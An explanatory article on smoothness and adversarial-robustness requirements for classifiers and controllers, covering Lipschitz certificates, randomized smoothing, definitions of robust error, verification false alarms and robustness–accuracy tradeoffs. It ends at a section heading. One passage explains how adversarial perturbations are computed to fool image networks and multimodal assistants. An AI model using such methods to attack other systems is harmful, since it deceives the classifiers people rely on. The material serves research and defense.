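# When demanding smooth behavior from an AI system conflicts with correct behavior

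## What smooth behavior means and why it is demanded

Many AI systems are functions that take an input and return an output. A smoothness requirement limits how much the output can change when the input changes a little. "Smooth" here mostly means "not too steep", though mathematicians use the word more strictly, for functions with derivatives of every order. Engineers impose smoothness requirements on image classifiers, robot controllers and aircraft software to protect against noise, attacks and jerky motion. These requirements do harm when a small change in the input should change the output sharply. For example, one pen stroke turns a 1 into a 7, and a classifier that gives both the same label is wrong about one of them.

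### Classifiers, controllers and distances

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the highest-scoring one. A controller takes a state, which is a set of measurements such as speed and distance to the car ahead, and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a motor command. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers in that field call the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state a policy.

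The label has to switch somewhere between a clear 1 and a clear 7. The inputs at which it switches form the decision boundary. The system's boundary differs from the correct one, and the system mislabels inputs that fall between the two.

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it. Suppose someone brightens one pixel of an image by 3 steps and darkens another by 4. The ℓ∞ distance between the old image and the new one is the largest single change, 4. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4², or 5. The two measures treat changes spread over many pixels very differently. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for ℓ2. If 1 stands for the full range of a pixel, or 255 brightness steps, then an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80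 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 allows every pixel to change by 8 steps.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest input change that a requirement covers. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used two common ℓ∞ budgets, 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). A change of 8/255 is hard to see, while a budget of 0.3 lets every pixel change by almost a third of the range from black to white.

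With a distance and a budget in hand, the most common smoothness requirement for classifiers takes one line. A classifier *f* has local robustness at an input *x* if, for every input *x′*,

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

Geometrically, the label stays constant throughout a ball of radius ε around *x*.

Outputs that are numbers, such as scores or motor commands, call for a different measure. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number *L* for which

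$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the steepest slope the function has anywhere. Take a braking command that runs from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking) and depends on the distance to an obstacle. If its Lipschitz constant is 0.5 per metre, the command can change by at most 0.5 over each metre, so it needs at least 2 metres to go from 0 to 1. Over that stretch the car brakes partially.

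A classifier's label cannot have a finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that people use "Lipschitz classifier" to mean one whose continuous scores have a known Lipschitz constant.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a guaranteed radius

If a network's scores change slowly as its input changes, a small enough perturbation is guaranteed not to change the label. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) begins with the simplest case, in which there are two labels and the sign of a single score determines which one the network assigns. To flip the label, a perturbation must move the score to zero. If the score is 3 and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2, no perturbation shorter than 3/2 can do that. The guaranteed radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the bound on the constant.

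With more labels, the quantity that matters is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Say the top two scores are 5 and 3. The label changes only if the gap of 2 closes, and the shortest way to close it is to lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 1. That moves the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of √2. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, the input must then move at least √2, about 1.41, as well. In general, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved, the label cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

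$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

A large gap guarantees little unless *L* is also known and small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, has a gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the gap falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34.

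This kind of guarantee is a form of certified robustness, a mathematical proof that the model's output is constant within the budget around an input. The proof covers only stability, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, if the model is confidently wrong at *x*, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighborhood.

### Why engineers want it

The demand became urgent when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that adding a hardly perceptible perturbation to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. The perturbation was found by searching for the change that most increased the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing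 Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that making them takes little computation. One computes, for each pixel, which direction raises the network's error, then pushes every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. One network in those experiments misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The weakness persists in much larger systems. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), chat assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

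Inputs also change without any attacker. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) lists sensor noise and uncleaned data among the reasons to verify local robustness. These reasons support a weaker demand than attacks do, because random noise rarely produces the worst perturbation of a given size. A system can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail local robustness for perturbations of the same size.

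A robot control policy that reacts strongly to tiny differences in the measured state sends rapidly fluctuating commands, which cause mechanical problems. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a small drone whose learned controller overheated the motors and sometimes left the drone unflyable. Training for smoother actions cut its power consumption by almost 80%. A similar problem occurs in buildings on a slower timescale. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used smoother policies to reduce the switching of heating and cooling equipment by 60%.

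The last reason concerns engineering practice more than danger. To verify software, an engineer needs a specification, a precise statement of what the software should do, and nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives this as the reason verification research has concentrated on local robustness, which remains well defined for images and text when a full specification is impractical. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents robustness as one of the properties "desirable for every network", so engineers don't have to write a new specification for each system.

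The check needs very little knowledge of the task. The engineer picks an input with a known label and looks for a nearby input to which the network assigns a different label. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that running the network once is enough to tell whether a candidate is a counterexample. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe the procedure for a classifier that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, moderately or fast. A verification tool can find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, or prove that none exists within a chosen distance.

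Engineers have an alternative to demanding smoothness when they can state the right behavior in physical terms. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) cites the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which has specifications over physical variables. The paper calls local robustness the most widely studied property. The popularity of local robustness rests on the convenient assumption that the correct label at the center of the ball is also correct everywhere inside it.

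### How engineers impose it

Researchers measure two kinds of accuracy when they train a classifier to be smooth. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by training the network on perturbed inputs. For each training example, it searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to give the altered input the original label. The search can miss the true worst case, so the method doesn't prove that the network is robust. Its results are still strong. Brau and colleagues report a best robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images and measured against known attacks.

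The design of a Lipschitz-limited network provides the proof. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and one run yields both the label and the guaranteed radius. For an ordinary network, the product is usually far higher than the true constant, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers for which the bound is nearly exact. With this method, Hu and colleagues reached a standard accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and certified correct labels for 41.2% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

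Randomized smoothing leaves the network as it is and averages over noise. The procedure adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the majority label. A small shift of the input barely alters the set of noisy copies, so it barely alters the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label is constant within the ℓ2 radius

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

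where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the vote shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 97.7% to 2.3%, the radius is 1.0. The price is a large number of runs per input and a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of certainty, because one can only estimate the vote shares by sampling.

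Robot engineers often take a simpler route and add a penalty for abrupt actions to the training objective.

### Two ways to be wrong

All of these methods have a strength setting that can be turned up too far. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that if the required radius is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which returns the same answer for every input. Such a classifier has perfect local robustness at any budget, but on ten equally common digits it is right only a tenth of the time. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports a milder form of the problem in robot control, where smoothing a policy across the whole state space reduces the range of behavior it can express.

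*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error by comparing a classifier with a labeling oracle, an idealized source of correct labels that a panel of people can stand in for. A system makes a sensitivity error when its output changes but the correct output does not, and an invariance error when the correct output changes but its own does not. A tendency to make invariance errors is called excessive invariance.

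A camera at a market stall reads handwritten price cards. One card shows 1250. A speck of dirt lands on it and the camera reads 7250, which is a sensitivity error. The seller wipes off the dirt and adds a forgotten decimal point, making the price 12.50, but the camera returns 1250, which is an invariance error. The speck and the decimal point are about the same size and darkness, so an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation budget that covers the speck also covers the decimal point. A camera that meets the smoothness requirement around the original card must therefore ignore both.

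Controllers make the same two errors, but to varying degrees. Suppose a car should brake fully at any distance under 20 metres and not at all beyond that. A braking command with a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 per metre cannot follow that rule. If it rises from 0 at 21 metres to 1 at 19, the car brakes at a quarter of full strength at 20.5 metres, when it should not brake at all, and at three quarters at 19.5 metres, when it should brake fully. An engineer can shift the ramp to run from 22 metres to 20. The car then always brakes fully when it should, but it brakes unnecessarily over 2 metres instead of 1.

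## What a robustness requirement asks near a decision boundary

Near the correct decision boundary, a perturbation within the budget can change the correct label. Counting a classifier's errors under perturbation therefore requires deciding which label the output should match. Researchers have not settled on one answer, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that the field has no universally agreed definition of this kind of error. A classifier that always gives the correct label can have a large error under one definition and none under another.

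### Three ways to count an error

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by what they compare the classifier's output with. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output at an input *x*, and *c*(*x*) the correct label. An input *x* counts as an error if some perturbed input *x′* within the budget meets the condition in the table.

| Type of error | Condition | Names in the literature |
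|---|---|---|
| Original-label error | $f(x') \neq c(x)$ | corrupted-instance, constant-in-the-ball |
| Current-label error | $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | error-region, exact-in-the-ball |
| Changed-output error | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | prediction-change |

In these terms, robust accuracy is the share of inputs without an original-label error, and local robustness forbids changed outputs.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, the correct label is the sign of the number, and ε is 0.1. The perfect rule returns "positive" at 0.05. A perturbation can move this input to −0.03, where the rule correctly returns "negative". This counts as a changed-output error and, because the label of 0.05 was positive, as an original-label error, but not as a current-label error. A perturbation can do the same to any input between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a tenth of the interval. So the perfect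 rule has original-label and changed-output errors of 10% each and a current-label error of zero.

No other rule has a lower original-label error. Each input between 0 and 0.2 can be paired with the input exactly 0.2 below it, so that 0.05 goes with −0.15. The two have opposite correct labels, and their midpoint, here −0.05, is within the budget of both. Any label a rule gives the midpoint is wrong for one member of the pair, so every pair contains at least one error. The pairs cover the stretch from −0.2 to 0.2, which is a fifth of the interval, so at least a tenth of the interval is in error.

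Two worse rules make the differences clearer. One switches from "negative" to "positive" at 0.1 instead of 0, and the other always returns "positive".

| Rule | Error without perturbation | Original-label error | Current-label error | Changed-output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0 (perfect) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Switches at 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 55% | 0% |

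The rule that switches at 0.1 mislabels every input between 0 and 0.1, yet it has the same original-label error as the perfect rule. An engineer who compared the two by robust accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the correct one. Current-label error distinguishes them, because inputs from −0.1 to 0.2, which make up 15% of the interval, can reach the inputs that the first rule mislabels. Changed-output error is lowest for the constant rule.

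A stricter definition counts a perturbation as an error only if the output is wrong and the correct label has stayed the same. Earlier work had shown that no classifier could be both robust and highly accurate on certain tasks, yet people seem to manage both when they look at pictures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) attributed this contradiction to an inexact definition of adversarial perturbation and proposed the stricter one. Under the stricter definition, the perfect rule in the interval example has no error. But it ignores invariance errors, because in those the correct label has changed.

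### When a constant answer scores better than the truth

In the interval example, no rule has a lower original-label error than the perfect rule, but on other tasks some rules do. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, considered parity rules, which label a string of zeros and ones by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so with a budget of one bit, the perfect rule has an original-label error rate of 100%. If all strings are equally likely, a rule that always gives the same label has an error rate of only 50%, as noted in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis on the same definitions.

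Parity is an extreme case, since the correct label is unstable everywhere. The thesis proves a similar result for much less unstable rules that require several conditions to hold at once. For example, suppose an alarm should sound only when three sensors are all on, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the perturbation budget is one sensor. The perfect alarm has an original-label error when all three sensors are on, because a perturbation can switch one off, and in the three cases where exactly one sensor is off, because a perturbation can switch it on. That makes four cases out of eight, or 50%. An alarm that never sounds has an error only when all three sensors are on, or 12.5% of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore 87.5%, compared with 50% for the perfect alarm.

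The constant rule has the lower error here because alarms are rare. It is wrong on a small class of inputs, while the perfect rule is counted wrong on that class and on every input next to it. Similarly, in the interval example, if the correct label is "positive" only on a strip less than 0.4 wide, ignoring the strip gives a lower original-label error than labeling it perfectly. A robustness requirement is therefore most likely to make a system miss rare conditions that occupy a narrow range of inputs, which include many hazards.

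### Why the original label remains the usual choice

Researchers can check for an original-label error using the correct label of a single input, which is already in the test data, but checking for a current-label error requires the correct label at every point in the ball. Gourdeau and colleagues note that this is generally impossible to compute for real-valued inputs, because the ball contains infinitely many points. Researchers can still use current-label error in proofs and approximate it by asking people to label selected inputs.

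Current-label error also makes learning harder. Suppose two warning lights always match in the training data, and the correct rule is either "follow the left light" or "follow the right light". No amount of such data can show which rule is correct. Once a perturbation changes one light, the two rules give different answers, so whatever a classifier returns for the altered input is wrong under one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that the classifier's current-label error, averaged over the two possible rules, is at least 50%, even though it may never make a mistake on unaltered inputs. They extended the argument to show that, under this measure, no method can learn any nontrivial class of rules on bit strings from a reasonable number of examples if it must succeed for every possible distribution of inputs. So although current-label error never penalizes a perfect rule, keeping it low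 requires information that ordinary training data may not contain.

If the correct label is constant within the budget around every input, Diochnos and colleagues observe, the three definitions coincide for a classifier that labels all unaltered inputs correctly. In the interval example, the perfect rule would have zero error under all three if no inputs ever occurred between −0.1 and 0.1. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) treats images and voice recordings as cases of this kind. The 2023 thesis accepts the assumption for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs look very different, but doubts it for MNIST, where a few strokes turn some 3s into 8s. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses current-label error because many inputs in its learning problems lie near the decision boundary. Much of the dispute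 over definitions thus depends on the share of inputs that lie within ε of the correct boundary, which can be measured.

### How overlapping classes cap robust accuracy

So far every input has had one correct label, but real inputs can be ambiguous. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph of an animal that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. The best choice for such an input is its most probable label. The Bayes classifier always makes that choice, so its error rate, called the Bayes error, is the lowest possible for that distribution of data.

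Zhang and Sun proved that a robustness requirement can raise this minimum and never lowers it. They treat the requirement as a change to the data that spreads each input's label over the whole ball around it, so a point near the boundary gets labels from both sides. This blurs the distribution, an operation called convolution. In the interval example the original Bayes error is zero. After blurring with ε = 0.1, a quarter of the labels that reach the point 0.05 are "negative", and the best rule for the blurred data is wrong 2.5% of the time. The robust error is higher, because a single wrong point anywhere in the ball makes the input an error. The inputs counted as errors are those in the blurred zone between −0.1 and 0.1, which make up 10% of the total, in agreement with the pairing argument.

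For real data, the same reasoning gives a cap on certified robust accuracy, which is robust accuracy backed by a proof. Zhang and Sun first tested this cap on Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two overlapping crescents. Its Bayes error is 8.54%, so no classifier's standard accuracy can exceed 91.46%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the cap on certified robust accuracy is 85.72%. A network trained for certified robustness reached 84.24%, which leaves little room for improvement.

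The calculated cap on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, is 67.49%. The best certified result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. By this calculation, most of the loss comes from the blur, and little comes from images that are ambiguous to start with. The estimated Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, are 3.1% to 5.2%, while the unavoidable robust errors are 25% to 33%.

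The CIFAR-10 cap is much less certain than the one for Moons. The equations that generate Moons are known, but nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small bump of probability around each available image and adding the bumps together. With 3,072 numbers per image, this estimate may make the classes overlap more than they do. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues report is 74%, which is above the cap of 67.49% even though their budget is four times as large. Known attacks may miss some of that network's failures, but the theoretical limit applies to every classifier, so the cap is probably too low. To answer the objection that real classes hardly overlap, Zhang and Sun point out that when several people relabeled the CIFAR-10 images, they disagreed about more than a third of them.

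### One radius cannot fit every direction

A smaller budget reduces these losses but also protects against fewer harmless changes. Suppose each input in the interval example gains a second number, brightness, that never affects the label. A ball of radius 0.1 around the input (0.05, 0) contains (−0.03, 0), whose correct label is different, but not (0.05, 0.5), whose correct label is the same. A classifier that labels the center correctly and meets the requirement must mislabel (−0.03, 0), and it may still mislabel (0.05, 0.5). Shrinking the radius to 0.04 removes the forced mistake but leaves even more changes in brightness uncovered.

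Tramèr and colleagues call this problem distance–oracle misalignment. A distance is aligned with the labeling oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its correct label than to any input with a different one. The usual distances between images are far from aligned. In one of their examples, replacing a hermit crab in a photograph with a strawberry changes the image by 22 in ℓ2 distance, while adding random noise of the same size doesn't change the correct label.

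Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a perfectly aligned distance, which might repair the requirement, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a distance, one can store one labeled example of each class and assign every new input the label of the nearest stored example. By the definition of alignment, the stored example with the correct label is always the nearest, so this classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a perfectly aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if their labels match and 1 if they differ.

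The result rules out a general recipe for a perfect distance, but a better distance may still be possible. For example, an engineer who knows that brightness is irrelevant can divide it by ten before measuring distances, so that the ball of radius 0.1 covers brightness changes of up to 1. The improvement comes entirely from knowledge of the task, which the standard requirement was meant to make unnecessary.

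### What verification tools report

A verification tool checks only the requirement it is given, so it treats a correct change of output the same way as a fault. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows this with the networks of the aircraft collision-avoidance system, which return one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In the example, an intruder aircraft is 15,000 feet to the left on a collision course. The pilot's aircraft flies at about 955 feet per second and the intruder at 1,050. The network advises a weak right turn.

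The tool calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a range of speeds at once. If the bounds stay within one advisory, it returns "verified". If they extend across the decision boundary, it returns "unproven". It returns "violated" only if every output in the range belongs to a different advisory from the one the engineer specified.

With 3% uncertainty in both speeds, the result is "verified". With 8%, it is "unproven", but only because the calculated bounds are wider than the true range of outputs. Splitting the range of intruder speeds in half and checking each half separately gives "verified" for both.

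At 25% the result is "unproven" even with a more precise method, and this time the network's advisory does change within the range. On its eighth attempt, a search found what the software calls an adversarial example. With the pilot's aircraft at 1,169 feet per second and the intruder at 802, the network advises "clear of conflict". That advice is right, because at those speeds and on unchanged headings the two aircraft pass about 12,000 feet apart. MathWorks comments on a similar case that the advisory makes sense, because the pilot has nothing to avoid when the intruder is slower. Retraining the network to remove this "adversarial example" would teach it to order an unnecessary turn.

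*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often such false alarms occur with images. They count a violation as false if an expert would accept the network's new label for the altered image. They ran αβ-CROWN, a leading verification tool, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the counterexamples it found. In one case, a network labeled a digit 0 and the perturbed version 6. The perturbed digit resembled both, so an expert would accept either label.

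Because the tool produced thousands of counterexamples, a group of other classifiers stood in for the expert, and any label that about 30% of them chose counted as acceptable. By this measure, 48 (6.9%) of the 695 violations for one MNIST network were false. The researchers then checked all 695 by hand and raised the count to 79 (11.4%). For a CIFAR-10 network, the same check raised the share from 2.0% to 5.7%. Most reported violations were therefore real faults, at least at these budgets. The MNIST budget was 0.03, a tenth of the commonly used 0.3. Human-labeling experiments have shown that some altered digits become different digits at 0.3.

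Afzal and colleagues also tried a requirement that tolerates ambiguity, one of several proposed replacements for local robustness. It lets the network return any label that the group of classifiers accepts for the original image. On the same MNIST network, the share of false violations fell to 3.2%, and 307 images passed verification, up from 294.

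## Whether robustness must cost accuracy: the mathematical results

Training a classifier to resist perturbations usually lowers its standard accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ limits on perturbation size. Standard accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with adversarial training at a limit of 2/255, and 79.6% at 8/255. At the 8/255 limit, adversarial training raised robust accuracy, measured on adversarially perturbed inputs, from 0% to 41.9%. On MNIST, adversarial training did not reduce standard accuracy at a limit of 0.1, but reduced it from 99.3% to 97.4% at 0.3.

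Researchers have proved that making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy in some settings but not in others. These results are compatible because the proofs rest on different assumptions about the data and the classifier. It is still an open question which assumptions fit real tasks.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of the input equals *y* with probability *p*, say 0.95. Each of the other *d* features is a small number η times *y*, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

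With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature alone.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label. For an input with the label +1, this lowers the average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, so its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature remains useful, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

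A classifier could try to combine both kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this cannot work well. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features contradict it. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label, and they conflict with the reliable feature in 95% of inputs instead of 5%. These conflicting inputs have exactly the same distribution as unaltered inputs with a conflict, so the classifier cannot treat them differently. It still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, so it is right on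 at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

The classifier could also gain some robust accuracy by contradicting both kinds of feature when they agree. But it would lose far more accuracy on unaltered inputs than it gained on attacked ones, because the two kinds agree on 95% of unaltered inputs and only 5% of attacked ones.

The limit rises quickly as the accuracy target falls. It is 76% at a standard accuracy of 96%, and 95% at a standard accuracy of 95%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches the 95% limit.

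### Whether the theorem covers every classifier

Later papers disagree about the scope of this result. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as applying to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and compare the sum with a threshold. If that were right, a more flexible model might avoid the conflict.

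The original theorem applies to "any classifier". Its proof uses only how often the classifier returns each label for the four combinations of reliable and weak features. It makes no assumption about how the classifier computes its answer, so the limit also applies to a neural network of any size.

The confusion may come from a second theorem in the same paper, which does concern linear classifiers and applies to this task when *p* is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√*d*. Ordinary training of a standard linear method gives standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training makes the same method ignore the weak features, and both accuracies equal *p*.

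### Whether the altered input keeps its old label

The attack makes the weak features follow the other class's distribution. With the numbers above, the weak features of a typical altered input favor the new label by about 66 million to 1, while the reliable feature favors the old one by 19 to 1. Someone who received this input with no reason to suspect an attack should therefore consider the new label more than 3 million times as likely as the old one.

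If the correct label is the most probable one, the attack has changed it. A robust classifier that keeps its old answer makes an invariance error, while the Bayes classifier is right to change its answer. The theorem defines error relative to the original label, so the Bayes classifier's new answer counts as wrong.

However, the label is often a fact about the world, and the input is only evidence of it. Suppose the 10,000 weak features are readings from a medical scan and the label is whether the patient is ill. Tampering with the file doesn't change the patient's condition, so the old label is still correct. In that case the theorem describes a real tradeoff for the hospital between using its best evidence and guarding against tampering. But if the readings change by the same amount because the patient has become ill, the old label is wrong. The two files may be identical, so a requirement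 that refers only to the input can't distinguish the two cases.

Tsipras and colleagues are concerned with inputs that have been tampered with. They suggest that networks beat people on some benchmarks because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They also recognize that larger perturbations can change an image's true class, and they list limits on perturbation size at which this could happen. They used one of these limits, 0.3 for MNIST, in training.

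### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a perturbation can change the answer.

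In the interval example from the previous section, the perfect rule has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 10%, while the rule that switches at 0.1 has 5% of each. Both rules have 90% robust accuracy, so we can tell which one is correct only by looking at the two types of error separately.

Boundary error can account for all of a rule's robust error. Zhang and colleagues considered the interval from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between "negative" and "positive". Every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the perfect rule has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%. A rule that always returns "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is half that of the perfect rule.

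Their training method, TRADES, minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for wrong answers on unaltered inputs and one for any difference between the classifier's score at an input and its score at the worst nearby input. A strength setting determines the balance between them. In the stripes example, turning it up moves the best solution from the perfect rule to the constant one. TRADES won a 2018 competition on adversarial images against about 2,000 submissions, and it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 57%, from about 47% for earlier defenses in the same setting.

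The smoothness penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it pushes the decision boundary away from the training inputs whether or not the correct boundary runs close to them. This helps when a network's boundary passes needlessly close to an image, but it does harm in the stripes.

### When the model is too simple

A conflict between accuracy and robustness can also come from the classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gave an example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 22,500 features, their sum averages 450 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 150, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250 and reverse the classifier's answer.

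Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial robust error on this task, however many features there are. A slightly more complex classifier solves the task by rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so the classifier's robust accuracy equals its standard accuracy. Rounding doesn't help on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because their weak features can take any value and a classifier can't recover the original value from an altered one.

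Nakkiran also proved an inequality for this task:

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{natural error})^{\gamma} \ge 1,$$

where γ is a positive constant. As natural error approaches zero, robust error must approach 100%. Morris and colleagues present the inequality as a result for linear classifiers in general, but Nakkiran proved it only for those whose weights are all 0 or 1, which simply add up a chosen subset of the features. Including more features makes such a classifier more accurate and gives the attacker more to shift.

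In a second example, a robust classifier has to be far more complex than an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier can use a single feature that reveals the label directly, but so faintly that a perturbation can erase it. A robust classifier has to rely on the remaining features, which determine the label only through a function that takes exponential time to compute.

Experiments on MNIST fit the idea that smoothness penalties reduce accuracy more in small models. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller and a larger network with TRADES at a perturbation budget of 0.1. When they raised the smoothness penalty from 1 to 6, the smaller network's standard accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5% and its robust accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The larger network's standard accuracy stayed at 99.6%, and its robust accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.7%.

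Flexibility doesn't always help. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied two classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves and gave the best robust rule among all possible classifiers. If the features vary independently, the rule gives each one the weight

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance} + \tau},$$

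where τ is zero without perturbations and grows with the budget. Suppose feature A averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a variance of 1, and feature B averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.01. Without perturbations, the weights are 1 and 20, and the rule is right 98.7% of the time. An ℓ2 budget of 0.54 cuts its robust accuracy to 0.5%. The best robust rule at that budget has τ = 1 and weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Its robust accuracy is 69%, but its standard accuracy is only 86%. No larger model or dataset can remove this loss, because the precise feature B is also the one that the attacker can most easily reverse. If both features had the same variance, τ would shrink both weights in proportion, and the robust rule would be identical to the ordinary one.

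### When the classes lie far apart

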